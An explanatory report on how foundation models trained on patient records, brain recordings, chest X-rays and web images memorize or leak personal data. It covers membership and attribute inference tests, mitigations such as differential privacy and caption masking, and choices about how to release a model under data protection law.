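Patient data is harder to assess than web pictures because the records are sensitive, there may be only a few hundred patients, and each patient may contribute dozens of scans or hours of heart recordings. As with the HIV clinic, merely knowing that someone's records were in the training data can reveal an illness. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives the example of a cancer cohort.

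### Training patients and new patients

Suppose a hospital trains an encoder on scans from 1,000 patients and publishes it. A clinic then uses the encoder to embed its own patients' scans and sends the embeddings to a research partner.

The hospital's 1,000 patients are at risk if the weights retain details of their scans, while the clinic's patients are at risk if the partner can work out their identity or state of health from the embeddings. The second risk can arise even if the encoder has memorized nothing, because an embedding is meant to describe its input.

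The two risks need different tests and remedies. Deleting a scan from the training set may protect the hospital patient it came from, but it does nothing for someone whose scan the clinic later embeds, because that person's privacy depends on who receives the embedding.

### Early tests on clinical notes

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, asked whether researchers could safely release a BERT model trained on notes that still identified patients. They trained BERT on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, and tried to recover personal health information from the model. They extracted nothing meaningful with simple probing methods.

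That result did not show what a stronger attack could do. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) later found a small but measurable difference between training-set members and non-members for Llemr, a model that answers clinical questions.

### Six tests on a health-record model

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) designed six tests for models trained on structured health records, which represent each patient as a timed sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results. They tested EHRMamba2, which produces embeddings and can also continue a record by generating possible next codes. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset open to researchers, so they knew which patients' records had been used in training.

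The tests assume that an outsider can only send prompts to the model. The outsider may know nothing about the patient, may know only their age, or may know the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of their record.

| Test | What the tester does | Result for EHRMamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| T1, trajectory | Compares the generated codes with the patient's real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the best matches were routine |
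| T2, sensitivity | Removes codes for a sensitive condition from the prompt and checks whether the model generates one | No patients flagged from age alone, up to 202 from 50 codes |
| T3, probing | Trains a classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from embeddings | AUC of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| T4, membership | Compares the model's scores for training and test patients | No significant difference |
| T5, perturbation | Changes an identifying detail, such as age, and repeats the prompt | Similar predictions at similar ages |
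| T6, subgroups | Repeats the checks for patients with rare codes and patients over 85 | Two rare codes needed review, and no one over 85 was flagged |

T1 has to account for similar codes as well as identical ones, because two antibiotics have more in common than an antibiotic and a painkiller. It matches the generated codes to the real ones in the way that gives the smallest total distance. Two codes are farther apart if they differ in meaning or occur hours apart. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran this test on 3,000 training patients and generated hundreds of continuations for each prompt. The closest matches came from short records full of common laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, so a close match may reveal very little.

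T2 looks for more harmful disclosures, in three categories of stigmatized conditions. It flags a patient if more than 30% of the generated continuations contain a code from the category. These are the results for prompts of 50 codes:

| Category | Patients with a condition | Patients flagged | Flags that were right | Affected patients found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
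| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The model found few of the affected patients, but its flags were right far more often than random guesses would be. This accuracy alone doesn't show memorization. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which Tonekaboni and colleagues consider a reasonable medical inference. Another was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who visited the emergency department and soon went home. The model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, although the researchers saw no relevant clue in the prompt.

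### Separating prediction from memory

Tonekaboni and colleagues use tuberculosis to illustrate the difference. A model should be able to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not do so for one with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record mentioned the disease.

T5 tries to distinguish memorization from general patterns by changing details that identify the patient. If a small change makes the sensitive prediction disappear, the model has probably memorized that person. Age is the only demographic information EHRMamba2 takes, so the researchers varied it. In two published examples, for hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, predictions were similar for people of similar ages. The predicted risk of alcohol abuse fell for older people, which looks like a general pattern.

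To check that T5 can detect memorization, the researchers built a toy model that always produced a rare digit after one particular opening. Every sequence generated from that opening contained the rare digit, but only 2.3% to 2.6% did after they changed the opening's first digit.

T5 could misclassify real memorization as general knowledge. If a model identifies a patient from an unusual series of procedures, changing the age may not affect the prediction. A developer could check for this by running T2 on patients left out of training. If, for example, 72% of the mental health flags were right for training patients and 71% for the others, memorization would explain very little of the accuracy. The published T2 results don't include this comparison. Training a second model without the flagged patients, as in the déjà vu experiments, would be a more direct test.

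The T3 result also needs careful interpretation, because the embeddings may contain information that the classifier did not detect. Many of the AUCs were exactly 0.500, which is what a classifier gets if it gives every patient the same score. But when the model generated codes from 50-code prompts, it predicted the same three categories with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75.

T4 scores each patient by the average log-probability of the least likely codes in their record. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher than those outside it, but the difference was not significant even with 1,024 codes per patient. Comparing the groups as a whole can still miss a few highly exposed patients.

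### Rare diagnoses and older patients

A rare code can make a patient easy to identify, so T6 used diagnoses and procedures that appeared only once in the training data. The testers entered the patient's age and the rare code, then checked whether the model linked them to sensitive conditions. Two codes raised concern, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. Both are very close in meaning to the sensitive category, so the model could have made the link without memorizing the patient's data.

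Patients over 85 make up about 5% of the dataset. The model flagged none of them for any sensitive category, and its AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.57. This is weak reassurance because there were few cases to find. In the test with 50-code prompts, about 0.6% of these patients had a substance abuse code, compared with 6.7% of patients overall. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend extra caution with this group because any leaked record would be easier to trace to a person.

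### Five tests on brain recordings

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, studied the risk to new patients. The audit covered BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, three encoders for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. It assumes that a service keeps the recordings private but releases their embeddings. Each of the five tests supports a different claim:

1. Train a decoder to predict the strength of the brain signal at each frequency from the embedding. As controls, repeat this with random numbers and with embeddings shuffled among the recordings. The score, or gain, is the decoder's correlation with the true values minus that of the better control.
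2. Repeat the first test with a time gap between the training and test recordings, then with different people in the two groups.
3. Try to match embeddings to people, but only when the attacker has reference recordings of every candidate.
4. Add noise to the embeddings or remove part of them, and measure both kinds of leakage at each strength.
5. Accept a change to training only if it reduces leakage and the model still meets a standard of usefulness set in advance.

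For BIOT, the gain was 0.86 when the decoder's training and test recordings came from the same people, and about 0.48 when they came from different people. The gain for people not in the training data was clearly above zero in all eight combinations of encoder and data, although each included only 10 to 23 people. A decoder built for one encoder also worked on the other two after Tai fitted a linear conversion between their embeddings.

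Signal strength at a given frequency can be private because it can reveal a person's state. In one test, a simple classifier used LaBraM embeddings to sort recordings from new people into five sleep stages. Its accuracy, averaged over the stages, was 51%, compared with 22% for the better control.

The attack's accuracy at identifying people varied more. With reference recordings of 20 people, it matched 95% of BIOT, 76% of LaBraM and 47% of EEGPT embeddings to the right person, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a sleep dataset with 13 people, it was right only 20% of the time.

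The reference and test recordings for the group of 20 came from the same session, so electrode placement may have helped identify people. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested a different EEG model on separate sessions and still identified people 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. Neither result means an attacker could name someone without a reference recording of them.

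### Why a clean membership result was not enough

Tai also ran a membership test based on LiRA on the same kinds of embeddings. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.70, so an assessor who saw only the lower figures might have approved the release. But the test only measures whether someone's data can be identified as part of the training set. An encoder that passed it perfectly could still be vulnerable to the sleep-stage attack, which targets the person whose recording was just embedded.

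Tai kept the encoders fixed and ran the membership test on small classifiers, or heads, trained on their embeddings. The test didn't cover the encoders' own training data either, so the audit can't show whether someone with BIOT's weights could identify the people whose recordings trained BIOT.

The inversion result is similarly narrow. Tai found no nearly identical neighbouring recordings, which rules out one way a decoder could succeed by copying, but did not attempt a full reconstruction. An embedding can preserve a signal's frequencies even if the exact signal is lost.

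Noise protected identity better than it protected attributes. The highest noise level tested cut identification from BIOT embeddings to 26%, but the attribute gain was still 0.345. The test of differentially private training used sleep stage as both the useful task and the leaked attribute. A defence could hardly pass that test, because any reduction in leakage also reduced usefulness.

### Chest X-ray models and unusual patients

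Heads can leak much more than they did in the EEG audit. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested heads trained on chest X-ray embeddings from three published encoders. For each setup, they ran LiRA with 200 heads, each trained on a random half of 10,500 patients, keeping all of a patient's images together.

The table gives results for RAD-DINO, an encoder built for radiology, on the CheXpert dataset. The second column shows how well the head detects disease in new patients.

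| Head | Disease AUC | Membership AUC | Training images found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Small neural network, 5 epochs | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% |
| Small neural network, 30 epochs | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% |

Longer training greatly increased leakage without making the head more useful. Tai's lower figures may be partly due to a weaker attack, which used six pairs of shadow models instead of 200 heads, though the data and heads also differed.

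The most exposed patients tended to have many findings, rare findings, or images unlike anyone else's. A patient's exposure had almost no relation to how clearly the embeddings encoded their age, sex or race. When Askari and Golnari erased most of the demographic information that a linear classifier could read, the membership AUC for the most exposed setup barely changed, going from 0.907 to 0.913. A hospital that compares leakage only between demographic groups could therefore overlook the patients at greatest risk.

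These results also concern the heads' training data. The RAD-DINO encoder was trained on CheXpert images, so an image left out of a head's training data may still have been used to train the encoder.

### When a training patient returns

The same person can be a training patient and later a new one. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined this case with diagnostic models in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients. For each patient's later records, they compared the predictions of models trained on that patient's older records with those of the other models.

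For random forests trained on emergency department records, the patient's history significantly changed the predictions for 2.25% of later records and 93.5% of the training records. For logistic regression, a simpler model, the figures were 0.04% and 0.8%. Knolle and colleagues found no significant changes when they divided the models at random instead. Most effects were small, but some appeared in heart recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

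The effect can also harm care. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it.

An insurer therefore might not need the exact training scan. The attack would be harder than the experiment because the insurer has only one published model, while the experiment averaged over 100 models in each group. The hospital with the HIV clinic could test this case by keeping each member's latest scan out of training and running the membership test on it.

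### Counting patients instead of images

An outsider with many images of one person has many chances to detect them. Suppose a test flags 3% of training images and 0.1% of other images, close to the result for the linear head. The outsider has 20 images of a patient and decides that the patient was in the training set if the test flags at least one. If the 20 results are independent, the chance of catching a member is

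1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

A test that looks weak on single images can therefore expose almost half of the patients, although the chance of wrongly flagging a non-member also rises, from 0.1% to 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

Images of one person are rarely independent. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings that two pathology encoders produced for 6,756 microscope slides. With TITAN, the average cosine similarity was 0.23 for slides from different hospitals, 0.74 for different patients at one hospital, and 0.90 for slides from the same patient. Some of this similarity is medical, since two slides from one patient may show the same tumour. Because the slides are so similar, a second one may add little new evidence.

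The table shows how this changes the calculation. In the middle row, the 20 images come from four visits, and the test flags either all five images from a visit or none.

| Independent results among the 20 images | Members caught | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | 46% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |

The rate at which the test flags images can also vary between patients. If the test flags 60% of the images from one member in 20 and none from the rest, the average is still 3% per image. The test can then identify only 5% of the members, however many images the outsider collects. The hospital should therefore measure patient-level rates directly instead of calculating them from the image-level rate.

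A tester should combine each patient's images in a way that matches what the outsider has. Testing one randomly chosen image per patient represents an insurer with a single scan, while averaging across a patient's images represents someone with the full set. The highest score is harder to interpret, because a patient with more images is more likely to get a high score by luck. When Askari and Golnari used the highest score, the number of images alone accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' exposure. With an average or a random image, it usually accounted for 4% or less.

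Averaging also helps less when the scores are correlated. If any two images of a patient have scores with correlation ρ, then n images reduce random error only as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent images would. With 20 images and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

The number of patients also limits how precisely a hospital can measure false positives. In their heart-signal study, Wang and colleagues combined scores from up to 2,000 segments per person. On two of the five datasets, attacks on the embeddings of two encoders found every member in the test group at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. But other results, such as 33%, 50% and 67%, suggest that some test groups contained only a few people, too few to check a 1% rate.

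If a hospital sets aside 6,000 scans from 300 patients, its sample size for estimating the test's false-positive rate per patient is 300. Even if the test wrongly flags none of these patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

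## Reducing memorization before release

If tests show unacceptable leakage, the developer can retrain with different settings, change the training data, or train with differential privacy. The first two options usually cost less, but they don't guarantee any limit on leakage, so the developer has to repeat the tests.

### Training settings

How much a model memorizes depends heavily on the training method. The table gives the déjà vu scores that Meehan and colleagues measured on projector embeddings. The score shows how much better a model predicts hidden objects than a reference model does. The last column shows how accurately a linear probe on the backbone classified new ImageNet pictures.

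| Training method | Déjà vu score | Backbone accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4% |
| Classifier trained with labels | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1% |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 54.4% |
| VICReg | 33.2 | 55.2% |

BYOL trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, without using mismatched pairs. It had the lowest memorization score and the best accuracy of the five self-supervised methods, so less memorization did not mean a worse encoder in this comparison.

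The ranking can change when the developer publishes only the backbone, because SimCLR's backbone memorized clearly more than VICReg's. Switching from VICReg to SimCLR because of the scores in the table could therefore increase memorization in a backbone-only release. Meehan and colleagues could still use SimCLR's backbone alone to recover pictures of dams from crops that showed only water.

Shorter training also reduces memorization. VICReg's memorization score more than tripled between 250 and 1,000 passes through the data. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* reports that a masked autoencoder's accuracy levelled off after a few hundred passes while memorization kept rising, so the later passes added privacy risk with little gain in accuracy. CLIP-type models may lose more accuracy from stopping early. When Jayaraman and colleagues stopped training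 after 20 passes instead of 200, memorization fell but did not disappear, and the model became less accurate.

Changing some training settings can reduce memorization with little loss of accuracy. VICReg's loss has an invariance weight, which controls how strongly training pulls two views of a picture together. The recommended value of 25 is close to the one that produced the most memorization. Raising it cut the déjà vu score sharply and barely changed accuracy. SimCLR's temperature, the constant τ in its loss, had a similar effect. In both cases memorization peaked within a narrow range of values, so a developer should test several values on either side of the default. Meehan and colleagues could not explain why some settings lead to so much more memorization than others.

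Jayaraman and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in CLIP-type models. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced memorization, though a substantial amount remained, and made the model more accurate, probably because the default suits larger training sets than the 10 million image-text pairs they used.

Smaller networks memorized less than larger ones, and the difference was greater for convolutional networks than for vision transformers.

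Fine-tuning is less dependable. Meehan and colleagues took a VICReg model trained for 1,000 passes over a set of pictures, then trained it for 20 more passes to classify the same pictures. The déjà vu score dropped at first, started to rise after five passes, and ended almost as high as before. Fine-tuning on different pictures might give a different result, but developers shouldn't assume that a later training stage will erase what an earlier one stored.

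### Duplicates and faces

Removing duplicates gives the model fewer chances to learn the same picture. Blurring faces removes a detail that could identify someone. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied both steps to 233 million image-caption pairs from LAION before training an encoder. Their results do not show how much either step alone reduced memorization.

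Blurring protects only what it covers. Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg on a face-blurred copy of ImageNet, and it still memorized at least a tenth of its training pictures. A model trained on a blurred photograph of someone at a political rally could still link the person's clothes or the street to the rally. The audit of CommonPool also found that automatic blurring misses many faces.

### Scoring individual records

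To remove the most exposed records, a developer first has to find them. One way is to compare an encoder f, trained with a picture x, with an encoder g, trained on the same data without it. The SSLMem score measures how much closer together f places the altered views of the picture:

SSLMem(x) = average distance between views of x under g − average distance between views of x under f.

Both averages also cover repeated training runs, because two runs on the same data produce different encoders. If the views of a photograph are 0.9 apart under g and 0.6 apart under f, its score is 0.3. An ordinary photograph might have views 0.5 apart under f, but if they are also 0.5 apart under g, its score is 0. EncoderMI also uses the closeness of an image's views to detect members of the training set.

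Training a separate g for every picture would take too much computation, so the researchers trained both encoders on a large shared set, then gave each some pictures of its own. For CIFAR-10, they used 40,000 shared pictures and another 5,000 for each encoder. They scored the 5,000 that only f saw.

CLIPMem applies the same idea to image-caption pairs. *Captured by Captions* first defines an alignment score for a model f, an image I and its caption T:

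A(f, I, T) = average similarity of I and T − average similarity of I to other captions − average similarity of T to other images.

The first average covers altered versions of the image, and of the caption if training altered captions too. The other images and captions come from outside both models' training sets. The memorization score is then

CLIPMem(I, T) = A(f, I, T) − A(g, I, T),

where g is a model trained without the pair. For example, f might give a pair a similarity of 0.80 and average similarities of 0.10 with the other captions and images, so its alignment is 0.60. If the figures for g are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15, its alignment is 0.15 and the CLIPMem score is 0.45.

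SSLMem scores and déjà vu tests can rank models differently. On ImageNet, a masked autoencoder had a lower SSLMem score than DINO or VICReg (0.271, compared with 0.309 and 0.311), but a slightly higher share of pictures memorized under the déjà vu test (21.3%, compared with 20.1% and 20.6%). A lower SSLMem score therefore does not by itself show that someone with part of a picture will learn less about the rest.

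### Should a developer remove the records with the highest scores?

The pictures with the highest SSLMem scores tend to be atypical, and encoders learn something useful from them. When researchers removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorized pictures from a CIFAR-10 training set, the retrained encoder did worse on three classification tasks than when they removed the same number at random.

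The same happened with an encoder trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to label every part of a scene. Its score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 45.4 with all the pictures, 44.4 without 20,000 random pictures, and 43.8 without the 20,000 most memorized. The extra 0.6-point drop is small, but it is an average, and the loss could be larger for some groups. For example, a hospital that removed every unusual chest scan might end up with an encoder that works poorly for patients with unusual anatomy.

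When images are paired with captions, a pair can also be unusual simply because its caption is wrong. *Captured by Captions* tested this by training a CLIP-type model on COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each, after shuffling the captions of 500 pairs. Those pairs had an average CLIPMem score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned ones. Even without any shuffling, pairs with wrong or vague captions had some of the highest scores, followed by those with atypical images.

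Removing up to 100 of the most memorized COCO pairs made the model more accurate. Somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, it began to do worse than after random removal. On 75,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 removals. The likely explanation is that the first pairs removed mostly have wrong captions, which teach the model nothing useful, while later ones include rare but correct examples.

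This suggests correcting or deleting badly captioned pairs first. For rare but correct records, the developer has to weigh the privacy of the people in them against the value of the examples. Removing the rarest records makes others the rarest, so the developer should score the remaining records again after retraining.

### Changing captions during training

Training usually crops and recolours an image each time the model uses it but leaves the caption unchanged, which makes the exact wording easy to memorize. Jayaraman and colleagues hid a random share of each caption's tokens, which are words or parts of words. They tested this on models trained on 10 million LAION image-caption pairs, using the population precision and recall gaps from the two-model test.

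| Tokens hidden | Precision gap | Recall gap | Difference in average recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9.1% | 9.2% | 0.034 |
| 30% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 0.013 |
| 50% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.007 |

Jayaraman and colleagues tried four ways to reduce memorization and found that hiding tokens gave the best compromise. With 30% of the tokens hidden, the precision gap fell by almost two-thirds, while accuracy at labelling ImageNet pictures from category names fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. The model also did better on a test of word order and relationships between objects.

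A model trained on partly hidden captions rarely sees a whole caption, although an outsider may query it with one. The developer should run the test with partly hidden captions as well as whole ones, because the model may respond more strongly to the versions it saw in training.

*Captured by Captions* describes two ways to vary captions without hiding words. The first is to give each image several captions and use a different one each time the image appears in training. With five captions per COCO image, the average CLIPMem score fell from 0.438 to 0.423, and linear probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63.1% to 64.9%. Captions written by a language model worked about as well as human ones, so the method can also be used on collections with only one caption per image. A developer with private photographs should run the language model locally to avoid disclosing the records to another company.

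The second is to add a little random noise to each caption's embedding before the model compares it with the images. The best setting, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, also reduced memorization and improved accuracy.

These results show that a CLIP-type model can memorize less without becoming less useful, but the reductions were modest. Even combining five captions with five artificial versions of each image lowered CLIPMem by only about 5%, to 0.417. That reduction can't be compared directly with the drop of almost two-thirds in the precision gap from hiding tokens, because CLIPMem measures the average strength of memorization and the precision gap counts affected records. A developer who needs a large reduction should measure both methods on the same model.

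There is some reason to focus on captions. When the researchers calculated SSLMem separately for each encoder, the text encoder scored 0.209 and the image encoder 0.168. However, they compared different human captions for the text encoder and crops of a single image for the image encoder. Captions vary in ways that crops don't, so this is only moderate evidence that the text encoder memorizes more.

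### Training with differential privacy

All of these measures could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record. Developers usually obtain this guarantee with a method called DP-SGD, which changes each training step:

1. Choose a random batch, in which each of the N training records has a probability B/N of appearing.
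2. For each record in the batch, calculate its gradient, the list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on that record.
3. Clip the gradient. If its length is more than a limit C, shrink it to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by B.
5. Use the result to update the weights.

The update is therefore based on

(1/B) × [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + noise],

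where gᵢ is the gradient for record i and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of σC. If C is 1, a gradient of (6, 8), which has a length of 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A very unusual picture can then influence the step no more than any other, and the noise hides most of the influence that remains.

Each step still reveals a little about the data, so the developer has to add up the privacy cost. A common method is Rényi differential privacy, which measures the cost of a step by how much one record can change the distribution of its results. A number α sets how much weight the measure gives to results that are especially revealing. If a step costs r at a given α, then T steps cost Tr, and the total converts to the usual ε and δ as

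ε = Tr + log[(α − 1)/α] − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1).

Suppose α is 10, δ is one in a million, and each step adds 0.002 to the Rényi divergence bound. Then ε is about 3.2 after 1,000 steps and about 5.2 after 2,000. Software repeats the calculation for many values of α and reports the lowest ε.

This is a problem for self-supervised methods that go through their data hundreds of times. A large training set helps because the developer can use bigger batches, which spread the noise over more records, without making any one record more likely to appear in a batch.

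### Image encoders with a privacy guarantee

DP-SGD needs a separate loss for each record. A masked autoencoder has one because it fills in the gaps in each picture without using any others. In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) used this property to train an encoder on LAION-400M with ε = 8. A linear probe on its embeddings classified 55.7% of new ImageNet pictures correctly, about as many as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

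The network first trained on computer-generated textures, which contain no personal data and so use none of the privacy budget. It could learn basic visual features such as edges from the textures before training on any photographs.

Sander and colleagues reached better accuracy with DP-Cap, which learns to caption images. A caption summarizes what matters in an image, so the model can learn more from each record than by predicting pixels. With ε = 8, the linear probe was 63.4% accurate for a medium-sized encoder and 65.8% for a large one. The medium-sized encoder reached 77.5% when trained without differential privacy.

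The gap was wider when the probe had only ten labelled pictures per category. All the results below are for the medium-sized encoder.

| Training pairs | ε | Accuracy with ten labelled pictures per category |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 233 million | No guarantee | 57.9% |
| 233 million | 8 | 31.8% |
| 233 million | 2 | 23.9% |
| 233 million | 1 | 19.9% |
| 23 million | 8 | 13.3% |
| 2.3 million | 8 | 8.1% |

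In Sander and colleagues' experiments, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size reduced performance more than tightening ε from 8 to 1. Smaller training sets required smaller batches to keep the same ε, so noise made up more of each update. Private training is also slow. A simple implementation for the large model would have taken about 61 days on 128 GPUs, and they reduced this to 13 days.

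The accuracy loss can be severe when the training set is small. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* used the ViP recipe on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With ε = 8, the SSLMem score fell from 0.307 to 0.107, but accuracy also fell from 69.4% to 33.7%. With ε = 20, the score was 0.182 and accuracy was 54.2%.

An ε of 8 gives a weak formal guarantee. Because e⁸ is almost 3,000, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members could catch practically every member, even when δ is zero. With ε = 2, it could catch at most about 7%. Models with a large ε often resist known attacks much better than this limit suggests, as the drop in SSLMem shows, but the developer has measured that protection without a mathematical guarantee of it. A full calculation of the privacy loss can also give a tighter limit than ε does.

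### Private training with matching pairs

DP-SGD is harder to apply to SimCLR and CLIP because they compare each record with all the others in the batch, so adding one record can change every gradient. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DP-GCL, which randomly divides the batch into small groups, compares records only within their group, and clips each group's gradient.

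The table shows why this helps for a batch of 1,000 image-caption pairs. The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change that one extra pair could cause, so a good method keeps that change small and the total signal large. DP-CLIP is an earlier method.

| What the developer clips | Limit on the change from one pair | Limit on the total signal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each pair's gradient, with comparisons across the batch | 2,001C | 1,000C |
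| The whole batch's gradient (DP-CLIP) | 2C | C |
| The gradients of 125 separate groups (DP-GCL) | 2C | 125C |

In practice the signal is smaller because the gradients of different groups partly cancel out. Small groups also provide fewer wrong matches to learn from, about 7 per pair in this example instead of 999. Groups of 4 to 16 worked best.

Across eight datasets and ε values of 1 and 10, DP-GCL was more accurate than DP-CLIP by an average of 5.6 percentage points at classifying images and 20.0 points at matching images with text. The older argument that this family of methods can't be trained privately therefore no longer holds, but comparing two private methods doesn't show how far DP-GCL's accuracy is from that of non-private training.

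### Chest X-ray encoders

Hospitals rarely have hundreds of millions of images, but they can start from an existing encoder and apply differential privacy when they fine-tune it. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares five starting points for a network that detects findings in chest X-rays. Two had already been trained on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays, one of them with differential privacy. The table gives the average AUC on five datasets, in percent.

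| Starting point | Fine-tuning without privacy | Fine-tuning with ε of at most 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays, without privacy | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| DINOv3, web images | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 |

The starting point mattered much more under strict privacy than without it. An encoder that already represents chest X-rays well has less to learn from noisy updates.

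The first row has the best results, but it gives no privacy guarantee to the patients in the original chest X-rays. Protecting them too lowered the result by about five points. This was still better than starting from DINOv3 at this strict setting, although DINOv3 did slightly better on one dataset when ε was 6 or 9. The ε in the table covers only the fine-tuning images, so a hospital that uses the same patients' scans in both stages has to add the privacy loss from the first stage.

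The smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, is the closest in size to the hospital's 20,000 scans. With ε of at most 1, the AUC was 85.4 when training started from the privately trained chest X-ray encoder, 77.9 from DINOv3 and 59.4 from ImageNet weights. Fine-tuning a suitable public encoder is therefore much more realistic for such a hospital than private training from random weights. However, these networks learned from diagnostic labels, and a self-supervised encoder might lose more or less accuracy.

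### VaultGemma and evidence at scale

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it described as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. They used the same data mixture as Gemma 2, an earlier family of models trained without differential privacy.

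"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" tests for memorization using about a million samples of the training text. The model is given 50 tokens from each sample, and its next 50 tokens are compared with the original continuation. The two count as a match if at most 10% of the text differs. VaultGemma produced no matches, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

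This is good evidence that private training can prevent copying in a large model. It is weaker evidence of protection against membership or attribute inference, because an attacker can learn that a text was in the training data, or recover a fact from it, without the model repeating 50 tokens. VaultGemma also doesn't process images.

Reducing memorization this way made the model much less useful. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and the Gemma 3 model scored 71.3%. Google's researchers compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

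A developer can't protect a whole model by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The model may already have memorized personal data from its first training stage, and private fine-tuning does not erase it. If a hospital fine-tunes DINOv3 with differential privacy, this protects its patients' data but not the people in the web photographs DINOv3 was first trained on.

### What the guarantee counts as one record

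VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a record with k copies, ε can be up to k times its stated value, so seven copies could turn an ε of 2 into 14. At 14, the formal limit no longer rules out any realistic attack. Removing duplicates is therefore worthwhile even with differential privacy.

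DP-GCL's guarantee likewise covers one image-caption pair rather than one person. With ε = 1 per scan, a patient with 20 scans could have an ε of 20. To give every patient the same guarantee, a hospital can choose batches by patient and combine all of a patient's scans in a batch into one gradient before clipping it. This usually requires more noise for the same ε, since there are fewer patients than scans.

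A mistake in the training code can also silently void the guarantee. The developer can check for this by running a membership test on records left out at random. If the measured privacy loss exceeds the stated ε by more than sampling error can explain, the implementation or the calculation is wrong.

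## Choosing what to release under data protection law

After testing a model, and perhaps retraining it, a developer must decide who may use it and in what form. In the European Union, this decision has legal consequences under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data (information about an identifiable person) but not anonymous information. A model can fall into either category, depending on what someone could realistically recover from it.

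### Release options

| Option | What an outsider gets | Safeguards the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Backbone, projector and any text encoder | None after the download |
| Backbone only | The backbone | None after the download, but the outsider lacks the other parts |
| Access on application | Weights, after signing an agreement | A list of recipients and a contract |
| Query service | Scores, labels or embeddings | Output filters, query limits, logs and withdrawal |
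| No release | Nothing, unless the model leaks | Full control over access |

Publishing only the backbone changes which attacks are possible, but it gives the developer no more control over released copies. Leaving out the projector reduces memorization much more for some training methods than for others. Withholding the text encoder of a CLIP-type model prevents direct searches by name. An outsider might be able to train a replacement, as Li and colleagues did for the missing decoder of a masked autoencoder, so the developer should test whether this is possible.

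A developer that runs a query service can round the scores or withhold embeddings, and can see from the logs that one account has submitted 20 altered copies of the same scan. The developer can also switch off the service within minutes. None of these safeguards work on a downloaded copy of the weights.

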